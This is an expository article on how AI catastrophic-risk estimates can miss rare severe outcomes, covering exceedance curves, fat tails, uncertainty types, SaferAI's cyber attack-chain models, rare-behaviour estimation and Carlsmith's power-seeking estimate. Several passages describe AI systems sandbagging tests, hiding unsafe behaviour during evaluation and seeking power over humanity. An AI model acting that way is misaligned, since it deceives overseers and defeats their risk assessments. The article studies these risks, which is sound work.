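# Representing low-probability severe outcomes in AI catastrophic-risk estimates

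## What an estimate of catastrophic AI risk contains

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk gives the probability that AI systems will cause harm on a very large scale within a stated period, usually a year. Developers can use such estimates when deciding whether to release a system, and regulators when deciding where to set limits. The threshold for catastrophic harm varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while a California law puts it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. AI systems have not caused harm on the larger scale, so the estimates come from risk models rather than counts of past events.

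A risk model is a structured calculation that turns assumptions about hazards, events and harm into an estimate of risk. But "model" is also the everyday word for the AI itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by calling the calculation a "risk model" and the thing being assessed an "AI system", which includes the tools and interfaces around the AI.

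### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? The answers form a table. Row $i$ holds a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

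$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

For an AI system, one row might describe a criminal group using the system to write ransomware that shuts down a hospital network, with a probability of 2% a year and damage of $300 million. The system's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard, or source of danger, but not yet a risk in this sense. Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone but a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than in a liner. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to AI test scores, which measure a capability but not the attackers, the targets or the path to harm.

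A common shortcut is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the rows. The sum is the expected loss, or mean, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run of identical years. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives this formula before the triplets. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm. The shortcut works well enough for a firm with thousands of small, unrelated losses.

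Kaplan and Garrick thought expected loss was misleading as a definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100 million. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and defined risk as a whole curve. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an average cannot support the choices of anyone who gives extra weight to the extremes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, also warns that expected loss can be small even when a severe outcome is possible.

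### Exceedance curves

Sorting the rows by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst, turns the table into a curve. For example, an invented system A has five scenarios, at most one of which happens in any year. The worst costs $1 trillion and has a yearly probability of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The next costs $100 billion and has a probability of 0.025%, so the chance of losing more than, say, $50 billion is 0.03%. A $10 billion scenario at 0.07% brings the chance of losing more than $5 billion to 0.1%. The other two are a $1 billion scenario at 0.9% and a $100 million scenario at 9%.

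An exceedance curve plots the running totals, with harm on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. It shows the yearly probability that harm is greater than each level. The curve never rises from left to right. Its far right end, the tail, contains the rare, most severe outcomes.

A second system, B, causes losses more often, but its largest possible loss is smaller. It has a 41% chance of a $100 million loss, a 4.9% chance of a $1 billion loss, a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, and no chance of a larger one.

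| Harm greater than | System A, yearly probability | System B, yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 46% |
| $500 million | 1% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.03% | 0 |
| $500 billion | 0.005% | 0 |

Both systems have an expected loss of $100 million a year. Losses of $1 billion or less account for 90% of B's expected loss, while the single trillion-dollar scenario accounts for half of A's. A's distribution is fat-tailed, meaning very large outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

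Other one-number summaries do no better. The median, which is the middle value when all possible years are ordered by harm, is zero for both systems because most years bring no loss. The 99th percentile is the lowest level that harm stays at or below with at least 99% probability. It is $100 million for A and $1 billion for B, so ranking by it would make A look ten times safer. The order reverses at the 99.99th percentile, which is $100 billion for A and $10 billion for B. Even the probability of a "catastrophe" can hide the difference. If a catastrophe is a loss above $1 billion, both systems have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, but only A's losses can reach $1 trillion.

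Kaplan and Garrick drew a pair of crossing curves like these and concluded that neither risk is simply bigger than the other. An insurer would still treat the two differently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that for the same expected loss, insurers must hold much larger capital buffers when losses are more variable.

Researchers have estimated curves of this kind from data for a related risk, cyber catastrophes. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, extracted more than 150 cyber incidents with several victims each from insurance claims of 2020 to 2024, and extrapolated the pattern to sizes that nobody has seen. They measure events against the breach of the MOVEit file-transfer software, which they value at $2 billion on a worst-case reading. They expect an event of that size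 about every 4 years, one 10 times as large every 28 years, 100 times as large every 206 years, 250 times as large every 474 years, and 1,000 times as large, or $2 trillion, every 906 years. The estimates for the largest events are very uncertain. For an event 100 times as large as MOVEit, the standard deviation is 621 years, three times the estimate.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Given that looseness, an analyst may be unsure of the curve. Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves, each with its own level of confidence. They imagined repeating the same course of action many times. The share of runs in which harm exceeds a given level is a frequency, which is a fact about the world. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, and an analyst can hold beliefs about a frequency. If the 90% curve stands at 0.4% for harm of $5 billion, the analyst is 90% confident that harm exceeds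 $5 billion in no more than 0.4% of runs.

Such a picture contains two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell illustrates with a die. If the die is fair, everyone knows that each face has a chance of 1/6, but nobody knows the next throw. This is random variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are unknown. This is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. Further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty. It cannot remove random variation, but *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that more data may give a better estimate of how large the variation is.

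The distinction between the two is less clear than the die example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that it is clear only within a given model, since one analyst can treat as random noise what another treats as missing knowledge. The two kinds are also hard to separate for a single event, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) observes of a single coin toss.

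Because of this merging, a figure such as 0.1% a year can describe very different situations. One is a well-understood hazard that strikes about once in a thousand years. Another is a system that is almost certainly harmless but has a 1% chance of being the sort that causes a catastrophe with a probability of 10% a year, which also works out to 0.1%. In the second case, a good test could move the estimate to nearly zero or up to 10%, but nobody could tell this from the figure alone.

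Touzet and colleagues hold that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outsiders have limited access, and developers have no full blueprint of how a system works because they fit it to data instead of designing each part. For high-stakes decisions, Touzet and colleagues favour the upper levels of a scale that Paté-Cornell set out in 1996. The levels run from a worst case to a single best estimate, then to one risk curve, then to a family of curves that separates random variation from lack of knowledge.

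Lack of knowledge comes in two kinds. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a risk model whose form is taken as given. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form, meaning which events, causes and dependencies the model contains. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares how physicists and machine-learning researchers use such terms, lists the two separately and describes the structural kind as "mismodelling". Touzet and colleagues make a similar distinction between estimation error, which more data can usually reduce, and approximation error, which remains however much data there is because the model's simplified form does not match the world.

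The cyber curve has both parameter and structural uncertainty. Henderson and colleagues fitted a power law, a curve on which every tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same factor, about 5.5 in their fit. They repeated the fit on 10,000 resampled versions of their data, and the spread of the results is the parameter uncertainty. The structural uncertainty is whether a power law is the right shape at all. Two alternative shapes with thinner tails fitted slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the team kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case bound.

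The power law fitted to victim counts, which stand in for losses, has an exponent of 1.74, and any pure power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite mean. Both alternative shapes have finite means. The same claims data are therefore compatible with either a finite or an infinite expected loss, depending on the choice of shape, and resampling within one shape would never reveal this.

### Three model families and one developer

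A model family is a group of risk models that share a basic structure but differ in details or inputs. Three families are enough to show how much estimates of AI catastrophe can differ.

Attack-chain models estimate the risk from people who misuse an AI system. The analyst splits an attack into steps, gives each step a probability, and combines the probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for the research organisation SaferAI. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A simulation draws values for all four from ranges given by experts, or by language models standing in for experts, and its main output is expected annual damage. In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher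 with the AI systems of the time than with little or no AI. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

Incident-extrapolation models, such as the one by Henderson and colleagues, start from recorded harm and extend the pattern, so they inherit any gaps or bias in the record. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, sort catastrophic events into the observed, the imagined and the unimagined, and warn against inferring future risks from observed events alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that most recorded cyberattacks come from people after money, who tend to choose peripheral targets because of costs. The data therefore include very little about the rare attacker who wants to bring down shared infrastructure. If that is right, a longer record of the same kind would not remove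 the bias.

Loss-of-control models cover scenarios in which people lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system, suddenly or gradually. Typical inputs are the probabilities that a system pursues goals its operators did not intend, that safeguards miss this, and that the system can then do large-scale damage. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that relevant historical data do not exist for this risk, which leaves the inputs largely to expert judgement. Some analysts do not use probabilities for this risk. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), for example, maps who controls what and how that control could fail.

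Suppose that analysts at one developer use a risk model from each family to estimate the probability that the developer's systems will cause a catastrophe, by any route, in the coming year. They apply the same threshold of harm in every estimate. The numbers are invented.

| Model family | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-chain | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extrapolation from incidents | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
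| Loss-of-control | 10% | 1 in 10 |

The highest figure is a thousand times the lowest. Better inputs would not close a gap of that size. Twice as many attackers would move the attack-chain figure to about 0.02%. The 10% arises from events for which the attack-chain model has no row in its table, so the disagreement is structural. (Real risk models often cover only some of the routes to harm, and Jackson and colleagues report a suggestion from their expert workshop that many of them may in effect give lower bounds. In the example each figure stands for the total, which makes the three rivals and not parts of a sum.)

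Observation helps little in the short run. Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but they have no such record for catastrophic AI risk. A year without a catastrophe is likely under all three families, with probabilities of 99.99%, 99.9% and 90%.

Jackson and colleagues see some value in this kind of disagreement because it points to the assumptions that matter most. But the developer has to publish something and decide whether to release its next system. The attack-chain figure alone would make the danger look remote, and the loss-of-control figure alone would make it look close. An average would depend heavily on which kind the analysts chose. Publishing all three figures side by side would be candid, but nobody could tell from them what to do. Each figure is also only one point on an exceedance curve, so it doesn't show how far beyond the threshold the harm might go. What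 should the developer report, and what should it and its regulators act on, when the risk models differ this much?

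## How severe outcomes drop out of a single risk model

Each figure in the developer's table comes from one risk model, and that model can leave out severe outcomes before anyone compares its figure with the other two. The attack-chain family has the best-documented example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for SaferAI, and Murray and colleagues used that method to build the nine cyber models. Both papers list their shortcuts, so a reader can trace what happens to severe outcomes from one input to the next.

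### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

First, the analyst chooses scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. The cyber study covers nine, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. The analyst then splits each scenario into the usual four factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success depends on completing every step of the attack, such as getting into the network, running malicious code and copying data out.

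The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers have no useful AI. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. Murray and colleagues assume ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. Nine steps in the attack each have a 50% to 90% chance of success, and multiplying these gives an attempt a 6.4% chance of succeeding overall. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The baseline risk is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

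An outside expert checks each baseline. To test this review, SaferAI falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. This is decent evidence that a reviewer can catch a wrong central value. But all three falsified values were chances of success, so the test did not cover estimates of extreme damage.

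The fourth step links the scenario to something measurable about AI. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. In the fifth step, experts assume that one benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate each factor for attackers who use that system. They give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. After a group discussion, they estimate again.

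This takes a lot of expert time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert, so they covered only one, ransomware against smaller firms. The team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds to estimate the other scenarios, and also the ransomware scenario for comparison. The study covers three levels of AI capability: the baseline, the best systems of autumn 2025, and a hypothetical "saturated" level at which a system solves every benchmark task.

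The sixth step turns the ranges into distributions and combines them. For probabilities, the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage, it fits a PERT distribution, which is a beta curve stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$. With a most likely value $m$, its mean is

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

A Monte Carlo simulation then runs many times. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. The result is a mixture of the experts' distributions, with each expert supplying an equal share of the runs.

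Drawing all four factors from the same expert in each run helps to preserve the tail. Suppose one expert puts all four factors at 1 and another puts them all at 10. Half the runs then give 10,000, and the mean is about 5,000. If the computer instead chose an expert afresh for each factor, only 1 run in 16 would give 10,000, and the mean would fall to about 915.

### What the cyber models produced

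The cyber study gives full figures for ransomware against smaller firms, based on 100,000 runs with the simulated experts.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Systems that solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

For AI systems as of autumn 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom and 17 times the most likely value. The method therefore produces a long upper tail, and that tail depends heavily on who supplies the inputs.

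The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The total risk based on the human estimates was also far more skewed, and its mean was above the middle half of the results. The human experts' distributions had heavier tails when the assumed AI was more capable, which is sensible because nobody has seen such systems in use, but the simulated experts' distributions didn't show this pattern. Eight of the nine models probably understate the extremes as well, since they rely on simulated experts alone.

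The width of a human expert's range sets the tail of the fitted curve, but for some experts it was a poor guide to how unsure they ought to have been. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people aware of their disagreement might. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

With the AI of autumn 2025, expected damage fell in only two models, those for state espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The other was that they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges they had seen, some of which were highly skewed. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so part of the fall was an artifact of the narrower ranges.

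### Damage per attack

Murray and colleagues identify damage per attack as likely to have a fat tail, but in the simulated estimates for ransomware against smaller firms, damage varies less than any other factor. With the AI of autumn 2025, the 95th percentile for the chance of success is 34 times the 5th. The same ratio is 16 for the number of attackers and 8 for attempts. For damage, it is 7 for the cost of recovery and 6 for the ransom.

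Severe outcomes drop out largely because the experts are asked for a range for the average damage, and an average varies much less than single attacks do. Murray and colleagues state in the methodology paper that the ranges cover uncertainty about the mean but not the variation around it. Each run of the simulation multiplies averages together.

The table's figure of $1.75 billion is therefore a level that the *average* yearly loss stays below with 95% confidence, according to the simulated experts, not a loss that one year in 20 would exceed. The output is not an exceedance curve, although the methodology paper gives the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum as an example of what the method can deliver. To produce such a curve, the analyst would need a second simulation inside the first that draws the varying outcomes of individual years. The paper mentions this two-level design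 as an extension but leaves it out for simplicity.

In principle, a correct average includes the rare disasters. But to estimate it, an expert has to average over events that nobody has seen, which Murray and colleagues concede is difficult to do intuitively.

The Pareto distribution is the simplest fat-tailed curve. It has a smallest possible loss $x_{\min}$ and an exponent $\alpha$, and the chance that an event costs more than $x$ is

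$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the mean is $\alpha x_{\min}/(\alpha - 1)$, and events larger than $k$ times the minimum contribute a share $k^{1-\alpha}$ of it. Take a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.1, which gives a mean of $11 million. (Henderson and colleagues state exponents in the other common way, which adds 1. On their scale this curve has an exponent of 2.1, so its tail is thinner than the one they fitted to victim counts.)

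| Loss greater than | Chance per event | Share of expected loss | Chance that 1,000 events include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7.9% | 79% | Practically 0 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | 63% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 0.05% | 50% | 61% |
| $1 trillion | 0.000025% | 25% | 99.97% |

Half the expected loss comes from events above $1 billion, or 1,000 times the minimum loss. Only about 1 event in 2,000 is that large, so 61% of records of 1,000 events contain none. The average loss in those records is about $5.5 million, half the true figure, and nothing in the data shows that larger losses are missing. In the other 39% of records, the average loss is typically too high, and in a few it is enormously so. An analyst with only one record cannot tell which kind it is.

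Real losses can't follow this curve at every size. About 16% of the expected loss comes from events above $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A lower ceiling on losses would reduce the mean, but a record of ordinary events also doesn't show where losses stop following the curve.

Asking about single attacks instead of averages would not be enough to solve the problem, because the fitted curve has a maximum and cuts off the tail even when the expert's answers are correct. An expert who knew this Pareto distribution exactly would give $1 million as both the lowest and the most likely loss, and $15 million as the 95th percentile. The PERT curve that matches those values stops at about $33 million, and its mean is $6 million instead of $11 million. It gives no probability to larger losses, which account for 71% of the Pareto distribution's expected loss.

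SaferAI chose bounded curves to rule out impossible values. This makes sense for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but less sense for damage, because analysts have little basis for saying what amount is impossible. The methodology paper lists gamma and log-normal distributions, which have no maximum, as alternatives for costs. Their tails are still thinner than a Pareto tail, so choosing one of them over a Pareto distribution would also matter.

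SaferAI's methodology paper accepts that the ranges probably lead to an underestimate of total risk when distributions are fat-tailed, and says that Murray and colleagues "would advocate tail risks to be modeled separately". The cyber study agrees that separate modelling would probably be more accurate than leaving experts to allow for the tail mentally, but neither paper builds a separate tail model. The cyber study also notes that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm to an expected value.

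### Dependence between factors and the choice of scenarios

Very bad years often require several things to go wrong together. Within one expert's set of estimates, the simulation draws each factor separately, so it rarely produces such a combination. For example, an expert who is unsure how skilled attackers are in general might give each of the nine steps a 5% chance of being in the top part of its range. If skill is the common cause, all nine should be there together in 5% of runs, but separate draws put them all there only about twice in a trillion runs.

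SaferAI reduces the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and by tying the estimates to the same AI capability. But its simulation leaves out other links. The methodology paper gives the example that more attackers would probably try as the chance of success rose, but the simulation draws the number of attackers and the chance of success without linking them.

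A more serious common cause is a failure of the AI tests. Testers may not bring out everything a system can do, or the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the system look weaker than it is, so every risk model that uses the test scores would underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues assume in their current models that the scores are accurate, but they expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter in a model that included it.

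The choice of scenarios excludes other severe outcomes before any numbers are estimated. SaferAI favoured attacks with a historical record and dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic. It acknowledges this bias in its methodology paper and defends it for a 12-month forecast, arguing that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the whole over so short a period. That may be true of their share of attacks, but it is less convincing for their share of harm, since in the Pareto example 0.05% of events cause half the loss. Experts whom SaferAI consulted suggested new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent that spreads a worm through self-driving cars.

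New attacks are also hard to model by multiplying a baseline. The cyber study considers amateurs who try to sabotage a uranium-processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers and the number of attempts are both zero, so no multiplier can produce a positive risk, and the analyst would have to choose new values from scratch. The team also sets the leak terms to zero, so the models assign no probability to routes they do not list.

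Some of the simplifications raise the estimates of expected damage. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, with no safeguards, and they leave out new defences that firms might adopt in response. But these assumptions mostly increase the kinds of loss already in the models and do not add the missing extreme losses. An analyst who treats them as a safety margin could end up with a figure that is too high for ordinary years and too low for catastrophic ones.

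### When tests find no failures

Frequency depends mainly on attackers in an attack-chain model, but in a loss-of-control model it depends on how often the AI system itself does something dangerous. Developers can test for such behavior, but the tests will often find none.

Finding nothing in a limited number of tests does not make the rate zero. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

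$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may well be zero, but a system that fails 3 times in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of passing all the tests. An analyst who enters zero in the risk model removes the possibility of failure, along with any severe outcome that depends on it.

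The bound is weak at the scale at which people use AI. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed systems process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to 1 in a billion, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

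Small samples provide even weaker evidence. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited independent verification of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers in the field that do cite it still reached 27.8%, calculated with a slightly different formula.

All these bounds depend on the tests being a random sample of real use. A developer who tests only polite questions learns little about hostile ones. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can cover the open-ended uses of a general-purpose system, and that a capable system might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. In that case, more tests of the same kind would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to real use.

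One response is to make the tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that runs a new system on a sample of real traffic before release. For 6 of 9 categories of forbidden content, this predicted how often the content appeared after release better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did. Compared with simply assuming that the previous rate would continue, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower. Direct testing of this kind also loses resolution once an event is rare enough, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

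### Estimating behaviour too rare to observe

Developers often look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Finding a failure shows that it is possible but doesn't give its probability, because the testers were looking for it. If they find none, they may simply not have looked hard enough.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability without finding a single bad input. The setting has three parts: a system $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs $x$, and a detector $C$ that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The target is

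$$P_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x)) = 1\big)$$

Even billions of samples may contain no catastrophe, so the proposal is to examine the network's internal workings. Suppose that the detector reacts only when 20 internal features are all active, and that each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by testing. But this estimate depends entirely on the independence assumption, as does the one from the simulated attack chain. If one cause switched on all 20 features, the probability could be as high as 1%.

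For a whole network, the Alignment Research Center considers working layer by layer. The analyst describes the activity in the first layer with a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal curve, then calculates the best simple description of the next layer, and continues to the output. The difficulty is similar to the one with the PERT curve, because a distribution scores well on the usual measure of fit by describing typical activity. A feature that signals lethal advice matters most for catastrophe, but the fit can drop it because it might be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. The centre leaves open what a better measure would be.

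The centre also says that it does not yet know how to build the catastrophe detector, and that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. It still sees a use for rough estimates. A system that only pretends to be safe would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested, and would therefore behave catastrophically far more often than a harmless system would by accident. So even an estimate that was wrong by a large factor could distinguish the two.

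Importance sampling is an established technique that makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a given prompt. The method alters the system's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original system was to give it:

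$$P(\text{harm}) = E_{\text{unsafe}}\left[\mathbf{1}(\text{harm}) \cdot \frac{p_{\text{original}}(\text{answer})}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(\text{answer})}\right]$$

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. The estimate can still be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces some kind of harm that the original can produce.

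Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from elicitation probabilities. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the system refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks harmless in a single test, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. Across many prompts these probabilities form a distribution, and most of the danger often comes from prompts at the upper end.

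The team converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large observations, gives conditions under which the highest scores follow a simple rule. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The team fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it. With 1,000 test prompts, they can observe the top 0.1% of scores and use the line to forecast the top 0.001%, which would matter to someone who sends 100,000 prompts.

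The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals or biological agents. When the extreme-value method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of its forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The team also fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts, while the extreme-value method used only the highest ten. The gap between the methods was largest in forecasts of how often a prompt would cross a danger level too rare to show up in the test set. There, the extreme-value method was off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, and the log-normal curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. Both methods started from the same prompts, so the difference comes from the assumed shape of the tail, which a curve can get badly wrong even when it fits most of the data well.

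When forecasting the risk from the most dangerous prompt, the log-normal curve also gave too low a figure more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Small probabilities also add up across many prompts. If each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

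Jones and colleagues acknowledge three limits. With only ten data points, the fitted line is sensitive to chance. Their largest simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while real use can be millions of times larger. They believe the line would extend that far but could not check this. They also used the same kind of prompt in testing and simulated deployment, while real attackers change their approach when one fails.

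Eshra and colleagues instead estimate an exceedance probability for the behaviour of a system that outsiders can only query. Their method, RareTrap, uses a second language model to help define a distribution of random prompts. It then searches for the most severe responses in stages. Suppose it keeps the worst 10% of responses, explores prompts close to the ones that caused them, and again keeps the worst 10%. After three stages, it has reached the worst 1 in 1,000. If half the responses in that group exceed the chosen level of severity, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.5$, or 1 in 2,000.

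RareTrap needed as few as 200 evaluations, and the team applied it to ten open-weight systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested for excessively long answers and, in the open-weight systems, endless repetition, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic. The estimates varied substantially with the language model that supplied the prompts, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare systems under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in actual use. To use such an estimate in a loss-of-control model, a developer would still have to judge how the random prompts relate to real ones, how often the behaviour leads to harm, and how large that harm could be.

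## How the estimate changes when the model's structure changes

Better tests and better-fitted tails improve a risk model's inputs, but the analyst also chooses the model's structure, and changing that can change the estimate more. Loss of control is a well-documented example because one researcher published every step of an estimate and other people then rebuilt it.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that people will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070, with disastrous results for humanity's long-term future. His argument concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. He split the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each,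 assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
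| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the final product to 5%. The running products also give something like an exceedance curve, with a 13.5% chance of more than $1 trillion in damage from this route and a 5.4% chance of permanent loss of power, but the headline estimate is only the curve's last point. A three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix also comes to about 5% but has no separate step for trillion-dollar damage. He deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement is not an independent check.

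The estimate can change a lot even when only the inputs change. When Carlsmith put low and high values into every step, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

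In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the revision doesn't include new probabilities for the steps, but small increases would have been enough. Raising each of the first five by about 15%, for example from 65% to 75% and from 40% to 46%, brings the product to 10.4%.

These figures cover the whole world over about half a century, so they aren't directly comparable with one developer's yearly estimate. Spread evenly over 49 years, 5% is about 0.1% a year. But an even spread is unrealistic, because the danger can't begin until someone builds such systems.

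### Shared causes and alternative routes

Multiplying the steps is correct if each probability really takes the earlier steps into account:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times \dots \times P(S_6 \mid S_1, \dots, S_5)$$

Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps are true, so they may treat the steps as less closely related than they are.

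Suppose that AI systems are either hard or easy to control, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. If they are hard to control, each of six steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening. If they are easy to control, each has a 20% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and an analyst who multiplies six of those gets 1.6%. The correct figure is the average of the two cases:

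$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^6) \approx 13.1\%$$

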